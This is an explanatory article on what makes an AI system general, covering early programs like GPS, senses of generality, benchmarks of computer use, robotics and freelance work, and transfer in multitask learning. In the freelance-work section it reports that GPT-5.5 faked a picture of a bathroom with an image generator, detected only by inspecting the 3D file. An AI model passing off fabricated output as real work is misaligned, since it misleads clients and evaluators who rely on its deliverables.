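# Generality in AI: whether one broad system differs in kind from many narrow ones, and how to measure it

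## What it means to call an AI system general

An AI system is general if it can do many different kinds of work. A language model that drafts a contract, explains a proof and repairs a piece of software is at least somewhat general, while a program that only plays chess is not. Researchers have wanted to build general systems since the 1950s, and since the early 2000s many of them have called the goal "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. They have never agreed on what "general" means, and the same system can count as general under one definition but not another.

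A task is a piece of work with an input, an expected output and a way of judging success. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) borrows a more formal definition from the computational linguist David Schlangen, in which a task is a mapping from a space of inputs to a space of outputs. A task can be specified by a description or by a list of input-output pairs that fit the description. The two may not match, since "name the objects in a photograph" covers far more than any collection of labelled photographs. A task also has a topic, such as law or cooking, and a separate task modality, which is the kind of operation it requires and the channel it uses.

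A system's breadth is the number of different tasks it can do to a stated standard. Its capability is how well it performs, or how hard the tasks are that it can do. A chess engine takes a position and outputs a move, and the result of the game determines whether its moves were good. Its breadth is one, or perhaps three or four if analysing finished games and solving chess puzzles count as separate tasks, but its capability is far beyond that of any human player. A system like this, built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, is called a narrow system, or specialist.

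Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Developers nevertheless train a language model on a single task, predicting the next word of a text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, grants that this task is as specific as chess, but argues that doing it well requires learning grammar and a great deal about the world. If he is right, a system trained on one task can still be general, and its generality depends on the range of tasks it can do after training.

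The language models of late 2026 can do far more than the chatbots of 2023. The strongest work as agents, carrying out long sequences of actions on a computer with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for generations. When OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, the company said, according to Musser, that AGI might have arrived or be close.

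### How generality became a goal

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, was an early program named for its intended generality. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed it in 1957 as a successor to their program for proving theorems in logic. Newell (1963) describes the design in detail in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*. The core of the program worked only with objects, operators that change objects, and differences between objects. Given a starting object and a target, the core compared the two, picked out a difference and searched a table for an operator likely to reduce it. If the operator could not be applied to the object as it stood, the core set a subgoal of changing the object so that the operator would apply, then repeated the process for that subgoal.

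Everything specific to a subject sat outside the program's core, in what Newell called a task environment. In one of his sample problems, the program had to turn the formula "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The logic task environment supplied the rules this required, for swapping the order of parts and for replacing "if" with "or".

Separating the core from the task environments was the new idea, but it also shows how far GPS was from general in practice. This version had two finished task environments, one for symbolic logic and one for Missionaries and Cannibals, a river-crossing puzzle. The core took up about 4,700 words of the computer's memory, the logic environment another 2,100 and the puzzle environment 900. Someone had to write another environment before GPS could work on a third kind of problem.

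The project failed as an attempt at general problem solving, although Raji and colleagues credit it with helping to establish general intelligence as an aim of the field. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, offered an explanation for the failure in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), which revisits the subject of his 1971 Turing Award lecture. He argued that problems in general do not take the form of one expression to be turned into another, and that most of the knowledge people use to solve them does not fit into rules for transforming expressions. He judged the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever".

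McCarthy proposed storing knowledge as plain statements of fact, independent of any use a program might later make of them. His example is the fact that two objects make a noise when they collide. Someone who knows this can use it to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain one, or to conclude, on hearing brakes squeal but no crash, that the cars did not hit each other. He contrasted this with MYCIN, a medical program with many rules for using symptoms and laboratory tests to infer which bacterium was causing an illness. MYCIN held a fair amount of medical knowledge, but in a form that was good for only that purpose, and it had no way to represent the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body.

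Writing down facts for every purpose turned out to be very hard. Birds fly, except penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet set in concrete, and a critic can always think of another exception. Logicians later found ways to let a program assume a case is normal unless it has information to the contrary, but McCarthy still found the general database of common sense elusive. He thought there "simply isn't a most general context," because for any statement one can devise a wider setting in which it fails.

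AI researchers moved from specialised programs towards general reasoning and back again. In a history of AI's disputes, Newell (1983) dates the one he calls "power versus generality" to 1965–1975. The major early programs had each taken one difficult, well-defined task, such as chess, theorem-proving or symbolic integration, and shown that a machine could do it. None could do the supposedly trivial things that people call common sense, so researchers turned for a while to toy problems that isolated everyday reasoning, such as working out how a monkey can reach some bananas. By 1975 that phase was over, and attention moved to expert systems, which drew their power from large amounts of knowledge about one specialised domain.

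By the end of the twentieth century, many in the field were content with specialised programs, but others were dissatisfied. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the then-new term AGI as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov. People who used the term wanted to return to the field's original goal.

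Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, in an article on future technologies and their risks. Goertzel disliked the obvious alternative, "strong AI", because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak and because it already had a meaning in the philosophy of mind.

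Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006) established the contrast between general and narrow AI in print. Its introduction, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes most of the field as "narrow AI", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, but acknowledges that some of these programs are extremely successful. About forty researchers met for a workshop on AGI in 2006, and a yearly conference began in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

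Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the new label was "a pejorative" that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time. She points out that "narrow" goals such as game-playing later helped advance the whole field. The rise of language models gives her some support, since predicting the next word also looks like a narrow goal.

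### Four things people mean by it

When people call a system general, they may mean that it does many tasks, that its skills rise and fall together, that it does every task up to some level of difficulty, or that it can learn new tasks. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

In its plainest sense, generality means breadth, or doing many tasks. Raji and colleagues report that researchers now often use the word for competence across a wide range of tasks and settings, but it is hard to specify which range. Pei Wang (2007) lists several candidates in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates. Only critics of AGI have ever proposed "all problems" as the target. "All problems that humans can solve" is the popular choice and makes language models look like the right path, though it measures generality against a single species. "All computable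 problems" has an exact mathematical definition, but its best-known model, an idealised agent called AIXI, is impossible to compute.

The idea that skills rise and fall together comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Goertzel considers it a strength of the name AGI that it recalls this factor. Generality in this sense describes how scores correlate across a population of people or systems, so testing one machine alone cannot show it. Some psychologists doubt that the general factor reflects any single ability even in humans. Alison Gopnik of Berkeley told Scientific American that some abilities can interfere with others, and that young children plan badly for reasons related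 to why they learn fast and flexibly.

One kind of generality is being able to do every task up to some level of difficulty. Suppose a test has fifty easy tasks and fifty hard ones. One system does all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, and another does twenty-five of each. Both score 50 out of 100 and have the same breadth, but a user can rely on the first system for any easy task, while everything the second does needs checking. People who complain that a very capable model still fails at something a child can do usually have this kind of generality in mind.

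The founders of the AGI field mostly understood generality as the ability to learn new tasks. Wang and Goertzel define their subject as intelligence as a general-purpose capability, including the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. They had earlier said that an AGI needs "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience" (quoted by Wang), not the ability to solve every kind of problem. Mahmood (2016), in *Some General Aspects of Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes a general set of skills from a general mechanism, such as a learning method, that could produce different skills in systems with different bodies and goals.

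Breadth is different from the ability to learn, as an invented example shows. A cabinet holds a hundred programs, each of which plays one board game at champion level, and a switch that reads the name of the game and starts the right program. Its breadth is one hundred games, more than any human champion's. But given a new game with one page of rules, the cabinet cannot make a sensible first move, and it will play no better after a thousand games because nothing inside it changes with experience. A ten-year-old who plays three games poorly will play the new one passably by the end of the afternoon. The cabinet's owner could commission a program for the new game, but then the programmer would have done the learning, as the programmers of GPS did whenever they wrote a new task environment.

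Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived comes from people using the term in different senses. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser, reasoning that there is no fixed limit to what one can ask of a language model. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says the same systems are not AGI because they must first take in the whole Internet, whereas a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person does and learn better from it. They could both be right, since Agüera y Arcas is talking about how much the models can do and Bach about how efficiently they learn to do it.

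### Two open questions

The cabinet raises the question of whether one broad system has something that many narrow ones together lack, in board games or any other field. Breadth alone cannot be the difference, because for any finite list of tasks somebody could in principle build one specialist per task and put them all behind a single switch. If the broad system has an advantage, it may be that it can reuse what it learns. A single system could learn McCarthy's fact about collisions once and use it in driving, carpentry and writing a detective story, while each specialist would have to learn it separately. It is hard to say whether this changes what the system can do in the end or only how much work it takes to build. Present-day models complicate matters further because they call on other programs to cover their weak spots, which makes it unclear whether one system did the work or several.

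The other question is what a test of generality should measure. The cabinet beats the child by a wide margin if we count tasks, but the child wins if we score progress on an unfamiliar game. Even counting tasks requires a list, and every list leaves something out. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include one for carrots and one for things found on a wall, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue that a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, likewise can't cover all of general ability, and that benchmark makers too often choose tasks because they were easy to collect. This is a stronger objection to reading a benchmark score as a total than to treating the tasks as a sample, provided we can say what they are a sample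 of.

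## Breadth of topics and breadth of task modalities

A list of tasks can be broadened by adding subjects or by adding kinds of work. Extending a written law exam to chemistry and cooking adds subjects. Requiring the test-taker to chop an onion, as well as explain how, adds a kind of work. An exam that gives a language model written questions on fifty subjects still tests only one kind of work, which is reading a question and writing an answer.

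A test can also keep the topic and change the task modality. In one task of Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a model has to deliver checkmate in one move with the hand of a simulated robot. The topic is still chess, and a mate in one is about the simplest kind of chess puzzle, but the model also has to find the pieces through a camera, steer an arm to the right square and open the fingers.

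### Channel and demand

"Modality" can refer to a task's channel or its demand, and the two are easy to confuse. The channel is the form of the system's inputs and outputs: text, images, sound or movement. The demand is what the system must do with them, such as recalling a fact, perceiving a scene, searching, controlling a machine in real time, managing a long project or learning on the job. Recalling the date of a treaty and negotiating a treaty by letter over six weeks both use text, but their demands are very different. When developers call a model multimodal, they usually mean only that it accepts images or sound as well as text, and it may still do nothing except answer questions about its inputs.

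One channel can sometimes substitute for another. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both with cameras alone by training them on more demonstrations. A missing channel is therefore weak evidence of a missing ability, and what two tasks demand is usually a better guide than their channels to whether they differ in kind.

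### A grid of topics and task modalities

Suppose a grid has 50 topics as rows and 6 task modalities as columns, for a total of 300 cells. A system that passes 2 modalities in every topic, such as recall and search in text, fills 100 cells, or 33%. It would still score 100% on a benchmark that samples topics only within those 2 modalities. Asking ten thousand questions would only make that 100% more precise, and adding topics would not reveal the gap either. With 100 topics, the system would fill 200 of 600 cells, still a third. Mastering one more modality across the original 50 topics would raise its coverage from 33% to 50%.

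Like the 100%, the 33% depends on choices about how to set up the grid. Some cells contain almost no real tasks, such as real-time control in tax law, and nobody would weight all the others equally. The number of columns is also a choice. Merging the four failed modalities into two would leave a grid of 200 cells, and the same system would fill half of it. But however one draws the columns, a benchmark doesn't measure performance on those it leaves out.

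Language models covered a wide range of topics before they covered a wide range of task types because of the data developers had to train them on. Andrew Ng explains in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that the public web covers a very wide range of topics, so training on it gave models broad knowledge. Teaching a model to use a web browser takes more work, because developers build many simulated environments in which the model repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng says a typical person generalises to far more kinds of task after much less reading and practice.

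### Horizontal and vertical generality

Large jobs span multiple topics and task modalities. *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, a short forum post, distinguishes horizontal generality, the ability to contribute to many different tasks, from vertical generality, the ability to complete a task with little outside help. It measures both using a hypothetical long list of tasks. A system's horizontal generality is the number of tasks to which it can contribute, and its vertical generality within one task is the share of the necessary thinking steps that it can do itself. A calculator has high horizontal but low vertical generality because it contributes to many jobs and finishes almost none. A cat has high vertical generality at being a cat, since it does everything that requires, but it is little use for other tasks.

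A commenter on the post applied the distinction to AI research. A system that could do everything OpenAI's research group does, without human help, would be vertically general in that job. It might still be unable to drive a car, because research does not require motor control or split-second reactions, and perhaps not even the ability to watch video. Driving covers few topics, but a system that perceives the road perfectly still cannot drive if it cannot steer in time. Another participant asked where a job ends, and whether a system has done all of the research if people supply the electricity and maintain the hardware. The reply was that a cat does not make its own air either. The share of steps a system can do depends on where one draws the job's boundary.

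A system that can do nineteen of a project's twenty steps has a vertical generality of 95%, but a person still has to be on hand for the twentieth and understand the work well enough to do it. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

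### How far performance varies with the kind of task

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, has made the most direct comparison across kinds of task. Its unit is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, at which the system succeeds half the time. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time the task takes a person, the predicted chance of success (leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests) is

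1 / (1 + e^(β · log₂(*t*/*h*)))

where β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's own, mostly software, tasks gave an average β of about 0.6. With that slope, a system whose horizon is one hour has a 77% chance on a fifteen-minute task and a 35% chance on a two-hour one.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) includes almost no new experiments. It fits the same curve to each of nine existing benchmarks with public scores and some record of how long the tasks take people. Data on Tesla's self-driving software needed a separate method.

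| Kind of task | 50% time horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer's screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful, as longer videos were barely harder | – |

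Within the first row, changing the topic from physics to programming moves the horizon by a factor of about four. Changing the operation to clicking through a web page moves it by a factor of 40 to 100. The need to interpret images cannot fully explain this gap, because horizons were about fifty times shorter on both computer-use benchmarks, and one of them supplies the page's underlying structure as text. OSWorld, the image benchmark, traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, but METR doubted that inaccurate clicking could explain the failures on the text benchmark.

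The comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate human timings for several benchmarks and assume the slope for some that had only an overall score. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated the usual error in its own software horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and the borrowed benchmarks are noisier. A fiftyfold gap is probably too large for these errors to explain. The first row is much weaker evidence that topics matter little, because its topics are all technical. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in any of the benchmarks.

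It is also unclear how large a difference in difficulty a fifty-fold gap represents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They studied only software, but if computer use follows the same pattern, models could close much of the gap quickly.

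There are signs that AI systems have closed some of this gap. OSWorld's tasks take people a median of about 112 seconds, and when *Where's my ten minute AGI* appeared, people succeeded on about 73% of them and the best systems on a little over 40%. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was showing GPT-6 Astra navigating a Texas government website and building 3D models of a house and a car transmission. OpenAI chose these demonstrations, and they don't provide a new time-horizon measurement. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), published in November, still relies on the 2025 ratio. METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable and that horizons across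 all valuable work probably span several orders of magnitude.

#### Controlling a body

The humanoid test with the chess puzzle is from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in November 2026. It gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. Full success in a scene scored 100, and partial progress earned part of that.

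GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average of 71.0 and full success in 61 of 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But across all the models, the robots got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine. "Controlling a body" is too coarse to be one column of the grid, because walking and pressing keys already look easy, while loading dishes and laundry does not.

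Language models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on a test by the robotics company XDOF with real two-armed robots, covering 16 tasks with 30 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among all the robot-control systems it tracks, ahead of those built only for robot control. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, however, the best language model finishes only one in ten, and each success takes about half an hour and costs about $115 in computing.

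#### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 real freelance projects that a person can do at a computer. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork, including architecture, game development, animation and data analysis, and took people a median of 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority finds the AI's at least as good.

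The best agent at launch in October 2025, Manus, scored 2.5%. That same autumn, OpenAI's GDPval benchmark seemed to show AI near parity with professionals. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026), and Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that raters preferred the leading model's work to the professional's in 47% of cases. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GDPval draws on kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. It therefore covers many occupations but few kinds of task. Windfall Trust notes that GDPval also gives the AI much more detailed instructions than a freelancer's client would.

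The agents' few successes in 2025 were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for charts. They failed most visibly where the work required looking at the result and correcting it, as in architecture and games. Some delivered eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes, or a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

Scores then rose fast. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better tools probably explain part of the rise, because the newer agents had a full desktop with over 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

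The July analysis also casts doubt on time horizons as a common measure of difficulty across different kinds of tasks. On these projects, a model's success rate did not fall as human working time rose; if anything, it rose slightly. Models finished digital art that would take a person hours, yet could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. Human working time predicts difficulty fairly well when tasks involve the same kind of operation, as in software, but poorly when the operations vary. Judging the work also requires its own skills. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and catching this required opening the 3D file and inspecting the 3D model inside.

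A system that scored 100% on the index would still have gaps, since the index leaves out physical work, teamwork, and projects that involve talking with the client, such as tutoring.

### Is text a universal interface?

Someone who thinks topic breadth is enough can reply that the grid has only one real column, because any task can be put into text. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (Hao, 2025) gives the example of a text that ends "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:". The most likely continuation is a correct Italian translation, so a model that predicts the next word well enough must be able to translate. The same applies to any task if the user can find a prompt where doing the task is the best way to predict what comes next.

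Language models now control robots by writing code, and across 21 models Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between scores on coding benchmarks and skill at robot control. This seems to count against the view of Rodney Brooks of MIT, quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, that language has nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. *Robot-Use Agents* argues that language-model agents can already use any digital tool and may soon be able to use any physical robot.

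Even so, the argument only works for a model that predicts well on the particular prompt. A model could predict ordinary web pages very well and still be unable to continue a list of joint angles for a robot catching a ball, because hardly any web pages contain such lists. Hao adds that good prediction reproduces a text's errors along with its facts. Although text could represent many kinds of task in principle, an exam of written questions on fifty subjects contains no joint angles, so a perfect score on it is no evidence that a model can predict them.

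Playground's data suggest that breadth in text and code was not enough for robot tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, so its odds of beating a given rival are roughly nine times the predicted odds. Playground suspects that developers have begun training models specifically for robots, but public results cannot confirm this.

Describing a task in words also requires a minimum length, which Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, measure in bits. A task's specificity, σ, is how much information an output must share with the one the user has in mind. "Write a poem" has low specificity, while reproducing one exact image has the highest possible, equal to *H*, the full uncertainty about the output. Ordinary language adds a translation gap, Δ, because it is not tailored to any one subject. For example, most bananas in pictures are yellow, but people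 seldom write "yellow banana". A description in words therefore needs at least σ + Δ bits. A formal specification, such as a program or an image file, takes *H* + *R* bits however loose the request, where *R* is the redundancy of the format. The description in words is therefore longer once σ exceeds *H* + *R* − Δ.

If, to use invented numbers, *H* is 1,000 bits, *R* is 50 and Δ is 250, the crossover is at a specificity of 800. A loose request, with a specificity of 20, might need as few as 270 bits in words, compared with 1,050 for the formal version. An exact request, with a specificity of 1,000, needs at least 1,250 bits in words. This is an argument against prose as an interface for precise work, but a weaker one against text in general, since program code is also text.

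Writing code helps a model less with perception, because the scene must first be turned into symbols. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports a test by the data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot. Working directly from what it saw, the model succeeded 90% of the time on the harder test of picking out objects. When it had to choose among preset motions from written descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on a simpler test. The preset motions may have lowered the score as much as the written descriptions did, so the test is suggestive at best. The result is consistent with *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), which tested models on questions that people find easy and attributed 73% of their wrong answers to visual perception.

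Physical tasks often impose time limits that a chess puzzle doesn't, and a correct answer that arrives late is a failure. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, in the setting that topped one general index, took more than four minutes to produce its first word. In that time, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels over three kilometres. Faster models exist, and *Robot-Use Agents* expects the delays to be surmountable. For now, a common workaround is to have another system handle the part of the job that needs fast responses. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot.

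## Transfer between tasks inside a single system

Counting the filled cells of a grid treats the cells as separate. That is correct for the cabinet of board-game programs, where improving the draughts program does nothing for the backgammon program. The cells usually aren't separate for a neural network, which stores what it has learned in millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Many parameters are used in every task, so training on one task can improve or worsen the network's performance on others. This effect is called transfer, and it is the most plausible candidate for something that one broad system has and many narrow ones lack.

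### How one network learns many tasks

Multitask learning means training one system on several tasks at once. For example, *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, a single network that learned 604 tasks, including some as different as playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm.

To train Gato, DeepMind converted words, images, button presses and the forces at a robot's joints into tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. The network learned to predict the next token in sequences of these, and DeepMind counted errors only on the tokens Gato would have to produce itself, such as the words of a caption. The finished network had one set of parameters and no setting for choosing a task. The earlier tokens in the sequence determined whether the next output was a word or a joint movement. Other multitask systems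 share most of the network but give each task its own output layer.

In both designs, training reduces a joint loss:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + w_kL_k(θ)

Here θ stands for the shared parameters, L₁ is the error on the first task, and w₁ is that task's weight, often its share of the training examples. Each training step nudges θ in a direction that lowers the total weighted error. Suppose captioning and chat have equal weight. If a small nudge to one parameter lowers the captioning error by 3 units and the chat error by 1, the system improves at both tasks. If the nudge lowers the captioning error by 3 but raises the chat error by 1, the total still falls, so training makes the change and the system gets worse at chat.

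### Gains and losses against a specialist

Researchers can measure transfer to a task by subtracting a specialist's score from the generalist's. The specialist should have the same design and the same training data for that task, but no data for any other. If the specialist scores higher, the transfer is negative. If the generalist is also larger, or has seen more examples of the task, the difference in scores partly reflects those advantages. High scores on many benchmarks, or scores that rise together across models, don't isolate transfer either.

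Clean comparisons of transfer between tasks are rare. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) trained three small language models to detect phishing, either on one collection of Enron emails or on a more varied mixture. The models trained on the mixture also took a more varied test. Performance was measured by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Gemma scored 0.60 when trained on the Enron emails and 0.91 when trained on the mixture, while Mistral went from 0.81 to 0.84 and Llama from 0.78 to 0.66. This looks like positive transfer for Gemma and Mistral and negative transfer for Llama, though some of the difference may come from the test.

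Stein's paradox gives a statistical reason to expect some benefit from learning even unrelated things together. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, present it as the best technical argument against their own position. Suppose someone has one noisy measurement of each of ten unrelated quantities. For three or more quantities, pulling all the estimates some way towards a common point gives a lower expected total squared error than taking each measurement at face value, whatever the true values are. If the noise in each measurement has a variance of 1, the separate estimates have an expected total squared error of 10. The pooled estimates can reduce this to 2 if the true values lie at the common point, and the gain shrinks towards zero as they lie further away.

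The guarantee covers only the total error, so one unusual quantity among the ten can end up with a worse estimate than it would have had alone. This is a small example of negative transfer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the argument leaves out the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Someone who plants false data in one set can distort a pooled estimate for all of them.

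More data reduces the benefit of pooling tasks. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a language model with the lowest possible loss on an even mixture of tasks also has the lowest possible loss on each task. It therefore matches a perfect specialist on the specialist's own task but can't beat it. However, a specialist may have learned to treat two cases as the same because its task never requires telling them apart, and it will then do worse on any task where the difference matters. Transfer should therefore help most where data are scarce and on tasks that no specialist has trained for.

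### A thousand fixed skills or a hundred that spread

The forum essay *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* compares two hypothetical systems. System A has 1,000 specific capabilities and no transfer between them. System B has only 100, but it can extend them to tasks slightly unlike the ones it knows. The essay argues that B's value relative to A depends on whether B can chain these extensions, using one skill to reach a neighbouring task and then that task to reach a more distant one.

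Suppose, for illustration, that each of B's original skills gives it two new ones. If the new skills lead to no others, B stops at 300 skills, far fewer than A has. If each new skill gives two more, B has 700 after the second round and 1,500 after the third. But if each round's skills are only 80% as good as the previous round's, those from the third round work about half as well as the originals, and a user who needs reliable work may still prefer A.

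The essay also proposes a "subtraction test" of whether anything of value would be missing if separate narrow models provided everything people want from AGI, such as mathematical reasoning and automated research. The essay suggests that nothing would be, because adaptability and transfer also seem to be specific capabilities that could go on the list of things people want.

Transfer can go on the list of capabilities, but only as a very odd entry. It could be a program that takes a description of an unfamiliar task with a few examples and produces a program that does the task. With this program-builder as its 1,001st capability, System A can start to do what B does. But the builder must start from nothing each time unless it can use what the other 1,000 programs have learned. If it can, knowledge passes between A's skills, and A is no longer a system without transfer. B's advantage over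 the original A is therefore better described as a connection between skills than as an extra skill. This argument doesn't require the connection to be inside a single network.

The essay also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best across all possible problems. This is a weak objection to B, because "all possible problems" includes those in which past examples are no guide to new ones, and nobody needs a system that does well on average across those. B requires only that the tasks people care about share some structure. For example, driving and carpentry both involve McCarthy's fact about collisions.

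A broad learner is less certain to pick up the shared structure when something easier also fits its training data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a language model to solve a problem with several parts. The more general learner can see all its earlier working at every step. The restricted one solves each part in a fresh context and passes only the answer back.

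On problems like those in training, the extra freedom costs little. A standard bound on the error of a learned rule, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

error ≤ (*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

where *b* is the length of the rule in bits and *n* the number of training examples. Choosing from a million times as many rules adds only about 20 bits, since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20. With 10,000 examples, that raises the bound by about 0.14 percentage points. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the general learner needed more examples but caught up. On problems only modestly longer than those in training, however, its accuracy collapsed, while the restricted learner stayed accurate. The general learner could find shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the answer throughout training. The experiment varied how much a model could see, not how many tasks it learned, so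 it isn't a direct test of System B. It does show that a learner can have the right rule within its reach and still fail on unfamiliar problems.

### Generalists against specialists

The generalist agent Gato did worse than specialist agents on games and control tasks, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of the field. It usually did better than versions of Gato trained on a single task, though it did worse on the Atari game Boxing. The second comparison is closer to a measure of transfer because the network design was the same. The first mattered more at the time to people who wanted to use AI. In *Closer to AGI?*, Loukides (2022) concluded that further training on top of a general base would bring far more short-term benefit than adding to Gato's 600 abilities.

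OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a general model with a system that OpenAI engineers specialised for one contest, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). They trained the general model o1 further on programming problems. They also wrote a procedure that split each contest problem into its scored parts, generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each part, grouped programs that behaved alike and chose 50 to submit. On the programming site Codeforces, o1 was rated 1,673. The extra training raised the rating to 1,807, and the full procedure raised it to 2,214.

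The next general model, o3, reached 2,724 without any of the hand-written procedure. On the 2024 IOI problems it scored 396 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, while the specialised system, o1-ioi, had scored 213. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of the fast one. OpenAI had also given o3 much more training, on more recent data, so the result is weak evidence that other subjects had made it better at programming, and better evidence that a specialist can become obsolete within one generation of general models. The specialist o1-ioi had easily beaten o1, the general model with which it shared a base.

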